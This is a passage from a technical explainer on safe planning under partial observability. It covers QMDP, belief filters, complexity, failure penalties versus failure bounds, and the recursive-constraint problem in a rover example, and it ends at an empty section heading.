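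QMDP assumes that the state will be visible after the next action. If the agent in the crossing could see the passage, it would earn 10 when the passage is clear and 4 when it is blocked. QMDP therefore scores LOOK at 0.9 × (10 − 1) + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 8.4, more than its true value of 7.82. It scores GO at 9 and chooses it, which is also the best choice on reward alone. But suppose the agent can also WAIT, which has no reward or penalty and reveals nothing. QMDP scores WAIT at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, higher than GO or LOOK. Since waiting doesn't change the belief, QMDP chooses WAIT at every step and never earns anything. It gives a sensor reading no value of its own because it assumes that waiting would reveal the state just as well.

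The error also makes plans look safer than they are. An agent that expected to see the passage after LOOK would predict a failure probability of 0 for the plan to look first, but the true probability is 0.01. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) shows that QMDP's value is an upper bound on the true value. Estimating risk the same way gives a lower bound on the true risk, which can prove that a limit is impossible to meet but not that a plan meets it.

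QMDP remains popular because it takes little computation and often works well enough. Sutton and Barto write in their teaching slides, *Partial Observability*, that it "can work surprisingly well". *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) finds that planners of this kind do well when the actions that change the belief also earn reward, and poorly when the agent has to give up reward to gain information. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) uses QMDP to choose physical nudges for people learning a movement. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls QMDP policies inherently suboptimal because they can't balance learning about the state against earning reward.

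### Sensing as a safety action

In the crossing, an agent that only maximizes reward does better without LOOK, but LOOK is worthwhile under a failure limit of 0.06. Without it, the agent's best option within that limit is to go in 60% of runs, chosen at random, and detour in the rest, which earns 7 on average. Looking first earns 7.82 and fails less often.

LightDark, a standard benchmark that Moss and colleagues use, requires the agent to spend longer gathering information. The agent lives on a line and can move up or down by one unit or stop. It should stop at the origin, but its position readings are noisy, and they get noisier farther from a light at y = 10. In the constrained version, the agent earns a reward only for stopping within one unit of the origin, and stopping anywhere else is a failure. Because the origin is far from the light, an agent near it may have to move toward the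 light to find out where it is, then return.

The failure bound determines how certain the agent must be. Suppose its belief is a normal distribution centred on the origin with a standard deviation of 1. If it stops now, it fails with probability 0.32. To meet a failure bound of 0.01, it needs a standard deviation below about 0.39. If the readings near the origin are too poor for that, it must go to the light and back, which takes at least 20 moves. With a reward of 100 and a discount factor of 0.95 (chosen for illustration), stopping at once is worth about 68, and the trip is worth at most 99 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 35. An agent that only maximized reward would therefore stop at once and miss the goal almost one time in three.

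Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, consider robots that have to reach a goal region while avoiding an unsafe one. They point out that a robot too uncertain about its position can neither confirm that it has arrived nor guarantee that it will stay safe. They conclude that these two objectives already require the robot to gather information, so the designer doesn't impose that as a third. Their test robot has a map but doesn't know its starting position, and it locates itself by detecting when it bumps into walls. It can do this because contact with a wall is harmless there. If the failure set included such contacts, the robot would need another way to find its position.

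Vahs and colleagues argue that avoiding collisions and gathering information are difficult to plan together in practice. Avoiding a collision requires fast reactions, and therefore short time steps. A trip to collect information is useful only after many such steps, so the planner may not look far enough ahead to discover it. They use a separate controller for each task, and the safety controller uses barrier functions defined on beliefs.

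### Filters and the states they lose

The exact update sums over all old states for every new state, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states. For continuous quantities such as position and speed, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no simple solution. Robots therefore track an approximate belief with a program called a filter, and the failure probability the planner computes is only as accurate as this approximation.

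A Kalman filter represents the belief as a normal distribution and stores only its mean and covariance. It shifts the mean according to the predicted motion and widens the distribution to allow for errors in that motion. It then moves the mean towards the new reading, by a larger fraction of the gap when the reading is more accurate compared with the prediction. If the motion is linear and all errors are normally distributed, the result is the exact belief.

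Moss and colleagues use a variant, the unscented Kalman filter, in their collision avoidance problem. It can handle nonlinear motion. A failure there is a relative altitude of at most 50 m when the two aircraft pass each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that the filter predicts a relative altitude of 100 m then, with a standard deviation of 40 m. The probability of a failure is about 11%. A new measurement puts the altitude at 150 m, with a standard deviation of 30 m. The filter gives it a weight of 40²/(40² + 30²) = 0.64, so the mean moves to 132 m. The standard deviation falls to 24 m, and the probability of a failure drops to about 0.03%. This last number depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, so the real risk could be many times higher if large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

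Kaelbling and colleagues explain why a Kalman filter would not work for their office robot. The robot's belief may put almost all the probability on two places, the north-east corners of the fourth and seventh floors. A normal distribution fitted to this belief would peak between them, where the robot almost certainly is not. A planner that relied on it would give too much weight to hazards on the fifth and sixth floors and too little to those on the fourth and seventh.

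A particle filter can represent a belief of any shape. It holds many guesses about the state, called particles, and the belief in a state is the share of particles in it. After each action, the filter moves every particle at random according to T. It weights each particle by the probability of the actual observation in that particle's state, then draws a new set in which heavily weighted particles tend to appear several times and lightly weighted ones tend to disappear. In the crossing example with 500 particles, about 50 start as "blocked". After a "clear" reading, the blocked particles have a total weight of 50 × 0.1 = 5, and the others have a total weight of 450 × 0.9 = 405. The blocked share is 5/410 ≈ 0.0122, as in the exact calculation, so the new set contains about six blocked particles.

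A particle filter can miss rare states. If a dangerous state has a probability of 0.001, the chance that none of 500 independently drawn particles is in it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If none is, the planner computes an immediate failure probability of 0 for an action that is fatal in that state. If one particle is in the state, the estimate is 0.002, twice the true value. The estimate is correct on average over many filters, but the agent acts on only one. For a 95% chance of including the state, the filter would need about 3,000 particles, and for a state with a probability of 0.00001 it would need about 300,000.

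The filter also can't recover a lost state if the hidden fact doesn't change, because it draws new particles by copying old ones. Suppose the agent in the crossing could look as often as it liked. After two "clear" readings, the true probability of a blocked passage is about 0.0014, and roughly half of all filters with 500 particles would have no "blocked" particle left. A "blocked" reading should then raise the probability to 0.0122, but in those filters it would stay at 0.

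Moss and colleagues use 500 particles for LightDark with a failure bound of 0.01. A state with a probability of 0.01 is missing from only 0.7% of such sets, so the problem is mild at this level. For the much smaller bounds that aviation requires, a designer can draw extra particles from the dangerous states and give each a smaller weight, but only for dangers the designer knows about. Using more particles also helps, up to the limits of the computer. Vahs and colleagues report real-time control with beliefs of more than 10,000 dimensions.

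The shortage gets worse inside a planner that looks ahead by simulation. POMCP, a widely used search algorithm, builds a tree of possible futures and approximates the belief at each point by the simulated states that reach it (Kong and Indelman, 2026, *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*). Few simulations reach each point deep in the tree, so the beliefs there consist of few particles and are even more likely to miss a rare danger.

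### How hard the planning is

Finding the best plan is difficult even with exact beliefs. With three actions and two observations, as in the crossing, there are 3^(2ᵗ − 1) possible plans for t steps if every action is available at every step. That is 27 plans for two steps, about 14 million for four and over 600 trillion for five. Most of them are worse than some other plan at every belief, and exact algorithms save time by discarding these early.

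Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that no such shortcut is likely to work in every case. When the agent sees the state, an algorithm can find the optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. When the state is hidden and the number of steps is fixed, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists consider such problems even less likely to have fast algorithms than NP-complete ones. With no observations, the problem is NP-complete, because the plan is then a single sequence of actions and doesn't need a response to every possible history. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that even if the designer could compute for as long as necessary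 in advance, an agent with limited time and memory most likely could not carry out an optimal policy.

Planning remains hard even when only simple policies are allowed. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* covers policies with short descriptions. As far as anyone knows, finding the best of these is harder than solving NP-complete problems, and so is calculating the exact expected reward of a single given policy. A failure probability is also an expected sum, so checking exactly whether a given plan meets its failure bound requires the same kind of calculation.

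If the process has no fixed end, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether a policy of a required quality exists, as Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. Their result covers discounted, undiscounted and average rewards, and problems in which the agent has to avoid certain states, which is what a failure bound without a deadline requires. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* notes that planning without a fixed end is undecidable in the worst case even when the agent makes no observations.

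Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximate answers only when there is no discounting. With a discount factor below 1, rewards far in the future hardly count, so a planner can stop after enough steps and know how large the error can be. A failure probability without a deadline has no such cut-off, because a failure counts in full however late it comes. Discounting failures makes the calculation manageable, but it also makes late failures look rarer than they are, as described earlier. A fixed mission length avoids both problems, although planning is still PSPACE-complete.

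These results concern the worst case. The tiger problem and the crossing have exact solutions, as do many larger problems with convenient structure. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) shows that when observations are informative enough, a much smaller MDP built from short windows of recent history approximates the POMDP well.

For large problems, planners rely on search by simulation, which has weaker guarantees. According to Kong and Indelman, the earlier theory for POMCP shows only that its estimates converge as the number of simulations grows without limit, so it doesn't bound the error for an agent that has half a second to decide. For a corrected version of the algorithm, they prove that large errors in the estimated value become less likely at a known rate as the number of simulations increases. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a fixed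 search depth and a minimum probability for every observation that can occur. It covers only the expected reward, so a planner with a failure bound needs a separate guarantee for its risk estimate.

That second guarantee doesn't require an optimal plan. An agent that misses the best policy loses some reward, but it is still safe if the policy it follows meets the bound. Simulation can often show whether a fixed policy meets the bound without an exact calculation. In the crossing, 49 simulated runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a plan's failure probability is below 0.06.

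## What a penalty in the reward can and cannot reproduce

The alternative to a failure bound is to add a failure penalty to the reward, which is meant to make a safer policy optimal. People call this "reward shaping", but the same name covers potential-based shaping, which gives a learner extra reward along the way without changing the optimal policy.

### Shaping that leaves the optimal policy alone

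An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may need a very long time to find that reward by trial and error. Designers therefore add small rewards for progress, but these can teach the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated cyclist that earned extra reward for approaching its goal. It was not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

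Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward. Their remedy uses a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, a cyclist that rides a full circle gains nothing, because the potential is the same at the end as at the start. Over a whole run, with or without discounting, each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so the value of every policy shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that, unless the designer knows more about the MDP, any other change except rescaling the reward can make the agent prefer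 a worse policy.

Eck and colleagues extended the method to POMDPs, where the potential is a function of the belief. In the crossing, a designer who wants to warn the agent about blocked passages might set the potential to −100 times the probability that the passage is blocked, and to 0 once the run is over. The initial belief then has a potential of −10, and an agent that goes at once receives 10 extra points for moving from −10 to 0. An agent that looks and reads "clear" receives 8.78 for the reading, since the potential rises to −1.22, and another 1.22 for its final action. If it reads "blocked", it loses 40 for the reading and gains 50 for its final action. The extra reward is 10 in every case, so the three plans are now worth 19, 17.82 and 14. Going at once still leads by 1.18 and still fails in one run out of ten, and a steeper potential would not change this.

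The cancellation requires every run to end with the same potential. If the designer gave a potential of −50 to runs that end in failure and 0 to all others, going at once would lose 50 × 0.1 = 5 points on average, so the potential would act as a failure penalty. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses potential differences to enforce a constraint when the state is visible. The agent's state includes a running record of how well it has met the constraint, and the potential grows as violations accumulate. At each step, the agent receives the old potential minus the new one. Over a run, these terms add up to the first potential minus the last, so the agent is penalized for the violation it has accumulated by the end. The term at each step stays bounded, whereas in an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues, the reward drops to minus infinity as soon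 as the agent exceeds its limit.

### From a bound to a price

Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty weight λ whenever a failure occurs, and a failure ends the run. Without discounting, the value of a policy falls by λ times its failure probability, so the planner maximizes V^π(b₀) − λ P_π(failure | b₀). The Lagrangian of the constrained problem differs from this only by a constant:

L(π, λ) = V^π(b₀) − λ [ P_π(failure | b₀) − Δ ], with λ ≥ 0

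The term λΔ is the same for every policy, so for a fixed λ, the policies that maximize the Lagrangian are the ones that solve the penalized POMDP. Δ affects only the choice of λ. A Lagrange multiplier is a λ that an algorithm adjusts until the policy meets the bound.

Every policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal under a constraint whose bound equals the policy's own failure probability. To see why, let π be optimal at some weight λ, and let its failure probability be Δ. A policy that earned more than π and failed no more often would also beat π in the penalized problem, which is impossible because π is optimal there. So no policy with a failure probability of at most Δ earns more than π. To find that bound, the designer has to compute π's failure probability or estimate it by simulation.

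In the crossing, the penalized values are linear in λ. The table gives them for the original passage, which is blocked with probability q = 0.1, and for a more dangerous one with q = 0.3.

| Plan | Value at q = 0.1 | Value at q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 9 − 0.1λ | 7 − 0.3λ |
| Look, then follow the reading | 7.82 − 0.01λ | 6.66 − 0.03λ |
| Detour | 4 | 4 |

At q = 0.1, looking first becomes better than going when λ exceeds (9 − 7.82)/(0.10 − 0.01) ≈ 13.1, and detouring becomes better than looking first when λ exceeds (7.82 − 4)/0.01 = 382. Each threshold is the reward the agent gives up per unit of failure probability avoided by switching to the safer plan. If the bound on failure probability is Δ = 0.01, the best policy is to look first, and any λ between 13.1 and 382 selects it. The largest suitable λ is about 29 times the smallest, so the designer needs only a rough estimate of the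 right penalty to get this policy.

### A fixed weight when the problem changes

Suppose the designer sets the weight to 50, and the passage later becomes blocked more often, with q = 0.3. Looking first is now worth 6.66 − 0.03 × 50 = 5.16, compared with 4 for the detour and −8 for going at once. The agent therefore still looks first, but it now fails in 3% of runs, three times the bound of 0.01. This choice is optimal under the penalty because switching to the detour would lower the reward by 2.66 and the failure probability by 0.03. That is a loss of 88.7 in reward per unit of failure probability, which exceeds the weight of 50.

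A weight between 88.7 and 382 would have kept the agent within the bound in both cases. But at q = 0.1 an agent with a weight of 50 behaves the same as one with a weight of 100, so testing the weight of 50 on the original passage would not have revealed the problem. The designer would have to work out failure probabilities for every q that might occur, which a constrained planner does anyway.

Even a weight in the safe range can reduce reward. With a weight of 100 and q = 0.3, the agent always detours and earns 4. Under the bound of 0.01, it could look first in a third of runs, chosen at random, and detour in the rest, which earns 4.89 and fails with probability 0.01. If q falls to 0.01, going at once meets the bound and earns 9.9, but an agent with a weight of 200 still looks first, which earns 8.34 and fails with probability 0.001.

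Changes to the task reward have a similar effect. If the reward for a clear passage is 20 instead of 10, looking first becomes better than going at once only at a penalty weight of 23.1. An agent with a weight of 20, which looked first when the reward was 10, now goes at once and fails ten times as often. The penalty has to rise with the reward to prevent this, while a bound on failure can stay the same. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a late failure, just as it shrinks a late cost.

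### Bounds that fall between two plans

The bound of 0.01 is convenient for the crossing at q = 0.1 because it equals the failure probability of looking first. With Δ = 0.05, the best policy goes at once with probability 4/9 and looks first with probability 5/9. It fails with probability (4/9) × 0.10 + (5/9) × 0.01 = 0.05 and earns 8.34 on average.

No penalty weight makes this mixture the only optimal policy. At a weight of 13.11 the planner picks going at once, and at 13.12 it picks looking, so the failure probability drops from 0.10 to 0.01. At the exact crossover, 118/9, the two plans and all their mixtures tie, so the 4/9 mixture is optimal, but so is going at once, which breaks the bound. An ordinary planner usually returns a deterministic policy, so it would return one of the two plans rather than the mixture.

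For any λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is at least as large as the reward of the best feasible policy. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual procedure for constrained MDPs, which is to look for the λ that minimizes this maximum. In the crossing with Δ = 0.05, this maximum is 9 at λ = 0, 9.82 at λ = 50, and lowest at the crossover, where it is 8.34. This lowest value equals the best reward under the bound, a property known as strong duality. Finding this λ therefore gives the reward of the best feasible policy, but doesn't identify that policy.

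*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point in terms of sets. The optimal policies of the constrained problem all belong to the set of policies that maximize the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but that set may contain many others. Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option with equal probability, every strategy gives Alice the same expected winnings. But if she always played rock, Bob could switch to paper and win. She can prevent him from gaining an advantage only by also picking each option with equal probability. Similarly, among the policies that maximize the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, only a constrained optimum has a Lagrangian value that can't be lowered by choosing a new multiplier after seeing the policy.

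Some designers want to avoid randomized policies. Szepesvári observes that randomization is hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, where people want to know why the system did what it did. But a penalty can fail to select the best deterministic plan. Suppose the agent can also GLANCE, which reduces the reward by 1, never gives a false alarm and misses half of all blocked passages. Glancing and then following the result earns 8.2 and fails with probability 0.05, so it is the best deterministic plan under a bound of 0.05. No penalty can select it, because the weight would have to be above 16 for it to beat going at once and below 9.5 for it to beat looking. Finding such plans directly is also hard. Szepesvári shows that even when the state is visible, checking whether any deterministic policy without memory satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard.

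This matters more when the available plans are far apart. The crossing has only three worth considering, so choosing to look first instead of using the mixture lowers the reward by 0.52. A problem with millions of policies will often have many efficient ones with failure probabilities close to Δ, and a well-chosen penalty weight can then come near the constrained optimum without mixing.

### Tasks that no weighting describes

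More policies do not always close the gap. In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, and returns to a base, R₀. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise be at the base as much as possible. The agent can solve this by flipping a fair coin at every step to choose between its two available actions, because it then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

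If rewards replace the two requirements, the agent earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can. It spends half its time there, which leaves half for the two regions together, less than the required two thirds. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent moves to R₁ and never leaves, and the same happens with R₂ if λ₂ is larger. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same and any behaviour is optimal. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constraints can specify tasks that fixed weights can't, and they stress that the example isn't contrived. The difficulty also arises without randomization. An agent with a memory could meet the requirements by repeating the sequence R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂, but no pair of weights would make that the only optimal policy.

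Szepesvári explains why changing the reward on the same states and actions would not help in general. In an ordinary MDP, some policy is optimal from every starting state, so the right action in a state doesn't depend on how often runs begin elsewhere. His counterexample has a left state and a right state, and only the first step counts. Runs that start on the right earn a reward of 1 and a safety credit of 1. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which earns no reward and uses no credit, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but uses one credit. The average credit across runs must not be negative. If three quarters of runs start on the left, the agent may move right in at most a third of those runs. If 60% start on the left, it may move right in at most two thirds of them. The best policy therefore depends on how often runs start on the left, even though the states, actions and rewards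 stay the same.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves that a stationary reward function, which depends on the state and action but not on time, cannot express the goals in a broad class of problems that includes constrained MDPs.

These results don't rule out a reward that depends on more than the original state. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state and penalizes the agent when that cost exceeds the limit. The same method can handle limits on expected cost, on the probability of exceeding a cost threshold, and on CVaR. Because the state includes the exact cost, a learner can tell which step broke the limit. In the paper's tests, this approach did better than leading constrained methods in reward, in keeping to the limits, or in both. Calvo-Fullana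 and colleagues add the multipliers to the state and keep adjusting them while the agent acts. In the monitoring task, the multiplier for a neglected region rises until the agent goes there.

Even the 4/9 mixture in the crossing has an equivalent of this kind. Before each run, the designer could draw a label, "bold" with probability 4/9 and "careful" with probability 5/9, show it to the agent and make it part of the state. With a penalty of 0 on bold runs and 50 on careful runs, an ordinary planner would go at once if the label is bold and look first if it is careful, which is the optimal policy for Δ = 0.05. But the designer has to solve the constrained problem first to find the 4/9.

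### When a large penalty is enough

The crossing has no such complications if the bound is zero. Any weight above 382 makes the agent detour, and detouring is the best policy that never fails. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough penalty works in this way for a wide range of control problems. The proof uses the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A car heading for a wall has left this set once it can no longer stop in time, even though it hasn't crashed yet. If the agent starts inside the set, actions have predictable effects, and every state outside the set leads to failure within some maximum time, then there is a finite threshold above which every optimal policy of the penalized problem never fails and collects as much reward as any policy that never fails. In theory, a penalty far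 above the threshold does no harm, because an agent that never fails never incurs it.

The threshold can be large when failure is slow to arrive. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot loses reward while it drives along a shelf and gains reward while it falls off the edge. It breaks when it hits the ground. With a discount that shrinks rewards by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time, a fall that lasts one unit requires a penalty of about 4.4. A fall that lasts five units requires about 295, because the robot collects reward for longer and the discount shrinks the later penalty more. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise placing the penalty as early as possible in the events that lead to failure, which for the robot would be at the edge of the shelf.

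Rewards that stand in for the real goal also raise the threshold. In a simulated satellite, any positive penalty is enough when the reward is 1 at the desired orbit and 0 everywhere else. The threshold is 111 when the satellite earns reward for being near the right altitude, whatever its speed, and 136 when it instead loses reward for high speeds and for using its thruster.

A hidden state undermines the assumption that actions have predictable effects. When failure is a matter of chance, the agent weighs the penalty by the probability of failure, so it takes a huge penalty to make the agent avoid a rare failure altogether. If the sensor in the crossing example had an error rate of 0.1% instead of 10%, looking first would earn 8.39 and fail with probability 0.0001, and the agent would detour only at penalty weights above about 44,000. When there are finitely many plans, a large enough finite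 penalty always makes the agent choose the safest one, but that penalty may be too large to be useful. If every plan carries some risk, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance and suggest bounding the risk instead.

They also show that their result fails if the designer permits any risk. In a small example, an agent can stay where it is or take a risky action that gives a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The constraint allows the agent to take the risky action with probability 0.1. Doing so is optimal only with a penalty of 10, and at that penalty every other probability from 0 to 1 is also optimal. For bounds above zero, they consider penalties alone ill-suited to the task.

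Penalties have worked better in practice than this might suggest. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which penalty methods found policies that satisfied the constraints and outperformed constrained learning algorithms such as CPO. They also warn that a very large penalty can discourage a learner from exploring or make the calculations numerically unstable. Their proof doesn't cover policies and values that a neural network approximates. A network that lowers its estimate for a dangerous state may also lower it for a safe one nearby, and it is still unknown whether a finite penalty is enough in that case.

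Rao and colleagues replace the weighted sum with two learned values, one for the task and one for safety, and cap the task value at the safety value. A large enough reward can outweigh a danger in a weighted sum, but under the cap, extra task reward adds nothing once the safety value is the smaller of the two. They report almost no safety violations after training in simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances. The method aims for zero failures and assumes the state is visible, so it is an alternative to a very large penalty, not to a bound such as Δ = 0.05.

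### Tuned costs in collision avoidance

ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, is the best-known safety application of POMDPs, and engineers built its logic using penalties they tuned. Moss and colleagues use a version of it as a test problem. In its unconstrained form, the system loses 1 point for a first alert or for reversing an earlier instruction, and 100 points for a near collision. Ignoring any later reversals, an alert is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.01. If the risk is 0.005, the system does not alert, even if an alert would remove the risk entirely.

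For a system that may fail in only one encounter out of 100,000, this is far too lax. To make an alert worthwhile whenever it removes a risk of 0.00001, the penalty for a near collision would have to be 100,000 points. But a system with that penalty would alert the crew in many harmless encounters, and pilots might stop taking its alerts seriously. To find a compromise, engineers choose costs, compute the policy, simulate many encounters, count near collisions and alerts, then adjust the costs and repeat.

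This procedure can produce a safe system because the engineers check each policy against a target for near collisions. That target is still a constraint, which people enforce between rounds of planning. Moss and colleagues likewise had to sweep the penalty from 10 to 1,000 for their comparison on another test problem. One successful round of tuning may serve for years if the encounters stay similar, but the engineers have to repeat it if the encounters change, as when q rose in the crossing.

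### If harm has a price

A failure rate of 0.03 under a bound of 0.01 need not be an error, though it has counted as one so far. Suppose each failure in the crossing destroys equipment worth exactly 50 points and does no other damage. At q = 0.3, looking first is then worth 5.16 after losses, and the detour is worth 4. An owner who insisted on the bound would give up more reward than the prevented losses were worth.

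Expected-utility theory supports the owner who uses the penalty. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions acts as if maximizing the average of a single number. One condition, independence, requires that a person who prefers A to B also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. A bound on failure violates this condition. With Δ = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the agent must prefer looking first to going at once, because going at once fails too often. If a fair coin decides whether the agent detours instead, going on heads and detouring on tails earns 6.5 and fails with probability 0.05, which is within the bound. Looking on heads and detouring on tails earns only 5.91. The agent now prefers the coin toss that includes going, a reversal that a fixed penalty never produces.

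The inconsistency wastes reward when several agents each have their own bound. Suppose one agent faces a passage with q = 0.1 and another a passage with q = 0.3, and each may fail with probability 0.02. Lowering the first agent's bound by 0.01 and raising the second's by the same amount would reduce the first agent's reward by 0.13 and increase the second's by 0.89, without changing the expected number of failures. Two agents with the same penalty weight would never miss such a gain, except where a bound falls between the failure probabilities of two plans and the agents can't mix those plans.

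Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis extends this line of thought to all goals. It holds that anything we might mean by a goal can be adequately described as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or rejecting it outright. Someone who wants a limit on failure can accept the mathematics but reject one of the conditions, for instance because they think no payoff could justify a 10% risk of killing a bystander.

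The argument for a penalty also assumes that somebody knows how large the penalty should be. For damaged equipment, the cost of repair or replacement may determine it. Governments do assign monetary values to deaths when they compare safety measures, but the people at risk may never have agreed to those values. An operator who collects the reward while others bear the harm also has a reason to set the penalty too low. An authority can limit the accident rate without knowing what each flight is worth to the airline.

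A designer can also combine a penalty with a constraint. If each failure loses 50 points and the law limits the failure probability to 0.01, the agent should choose the policy with the highest reward after losses among those that meet the limit. At q = 0.3, it would look first in a third of runs and detour in the rest, for a value of 4.39 after losses. At q = 0.1, it would look first every time, and the legal limit would not reduce its value.

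## Whether the limit holds at the start or at every belief

Zhitnikov and Indelman object that a limit on the whole run averages over the readings the agent might receive, so it can permit an action that the latest reading has shown to be dangerous. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent following an optimal policy can knowingly exceed its limit in half of all runs, and proposes a stricter model that forbids this.

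### The rover in the cave

In their example, a rover has to drive through one of two tunnels, A or B. Rocks damage its wheels, at a cost of 10, and the expected total cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5. In the version that Ho and colleagues solve by hand, the rover can commit to tunnel B at the start, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5. It can also drive up to the tunnels, take a reading that is right 80% of the time, and then decide. Tunnel A gives a reward of 12. Its expected cost is 0.8 × 10 = 8 after a reading of "rock" and 2 after a reading of "no rock".

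The optimal policy is to drive up and enter tunnel A regardless of the reading. It earns 12, and its expected cost is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, just within the limit. But in half the runs the rover sees signs of rock and still enters the tunnel, at an expected cost of 8, although it could turn away at a cost within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They attribute it to how the problem is formulated, not to any algorithm, since every exact solution has it. Banning randomized policies wouldn't prevent it, because this policy is deterministic.

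Randomized policies have the same property. In the crossing with Δ = 0.05, the best policy goes at once in 4/9 of runs. In those runs, the agent accepts a risk of 0.10, twice the bound, because the other runs are safer.

An operator who cares only about the fleet's totals has no reason to object to the rover's policy. Tunnel B causes 5 units of damage in every run, while tunnel A causes 10 in half of its runs and none in the rest. Across a thousand rovers, both plans therefore cause the same expected damage, and tunnel A earns 2,000 more points. Someone riding in a rover whose sensor has just reported rock would have reason to object, because other rovers' undamaged trips don't make this one safer.

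### Why Bellman's principle fails

Planners for ordinary POMDPs rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that an optimal policy is also optimal from every later belief it can reach. A planner can therefore work backwards, finding the best plan for each later belief separately and then using those plans to choose the first action.

If the limit applies only at the start, the rover can't plan for its two later beliefs separately. It is allowed to enter tunnel A after a "rock" reading only because the other branch has a cost of 2. If that branch had a cost of 3, the average would be 5.5 and the same decision would break the limit. So the right action after "rock" depends on what the rover would have done after "no rock", even though it knows it didn't get that reading.

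In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Moshe Haviv had found the same failure in problems where the agent sees the state. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. From the start it moves, with equal probability, either to a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states or to a state y, where the agent makes its only choice. Option a leads to a reward of 10 per step, and option b to 20 per step with 10% of the time in bad states. An agent that begins at y should choose b, since 10% is within the limit, but one that reaches y from the original start must choose a, because b would bring the overall average to 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 15%.

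Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. The chance of landing in the bad region has already used up part of the 12.5%, and an agent at y has only 5% left. They prove that a version of Bellman's principle holds in general if the limit at each later state accounts for this "residual slackness".

The correction can also loosen the limit, and Chong and colleagues admit that the results are then hard to defend. In another of their examples, a person is allowed to be broke at most 30% of the time and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is 1%, their formula raises the limit after a win to 1,020% of the time. Nobody could exceed that, so the optimal plan is to squander the money. Similarly, the rover's limit rises from 5 to 8 after a reading of "rock", because the other half of the runs costs only 2.

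These shifting limits make replanning inconsistent. Suppose the rover replans after every reading, each time with a limit of 5 from that point on. At the start it plans to enter tunnel A for a reward of 12, so it drives up. If it then sees rock, the new plan has to keep the expected cost within 5, so the rover turns away, even though it drove up because it planned to enter. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a replanning agent earned 6.12 on average, about half of the planned 12 and well below the 10 it would have earned by committing to tunnel B.

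Haviv's remedy was to require the limit to hold in every run with probability one. In his example, this leaves no feasible policy, because half of the runs end in the region with 20% bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest imposing limits only on what the agent's decisions can influence. The limit would then apply to the two regions that can follow y but not to the third, and b would be the right choice at y wherever the run began.

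*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also studies a limit that must hold on every run, but with visible states. The agent tracks its cost so far and may take an action only if no possible outcome would push the total over the budget. In the cave, this would rule out tunnel A even after a reading of "no rock", because there is still a 20% chance of a cost of 10. Ho and colleagues consider such limits too conservative for POMDPs and look for something in between.

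### The remaining cost allowance

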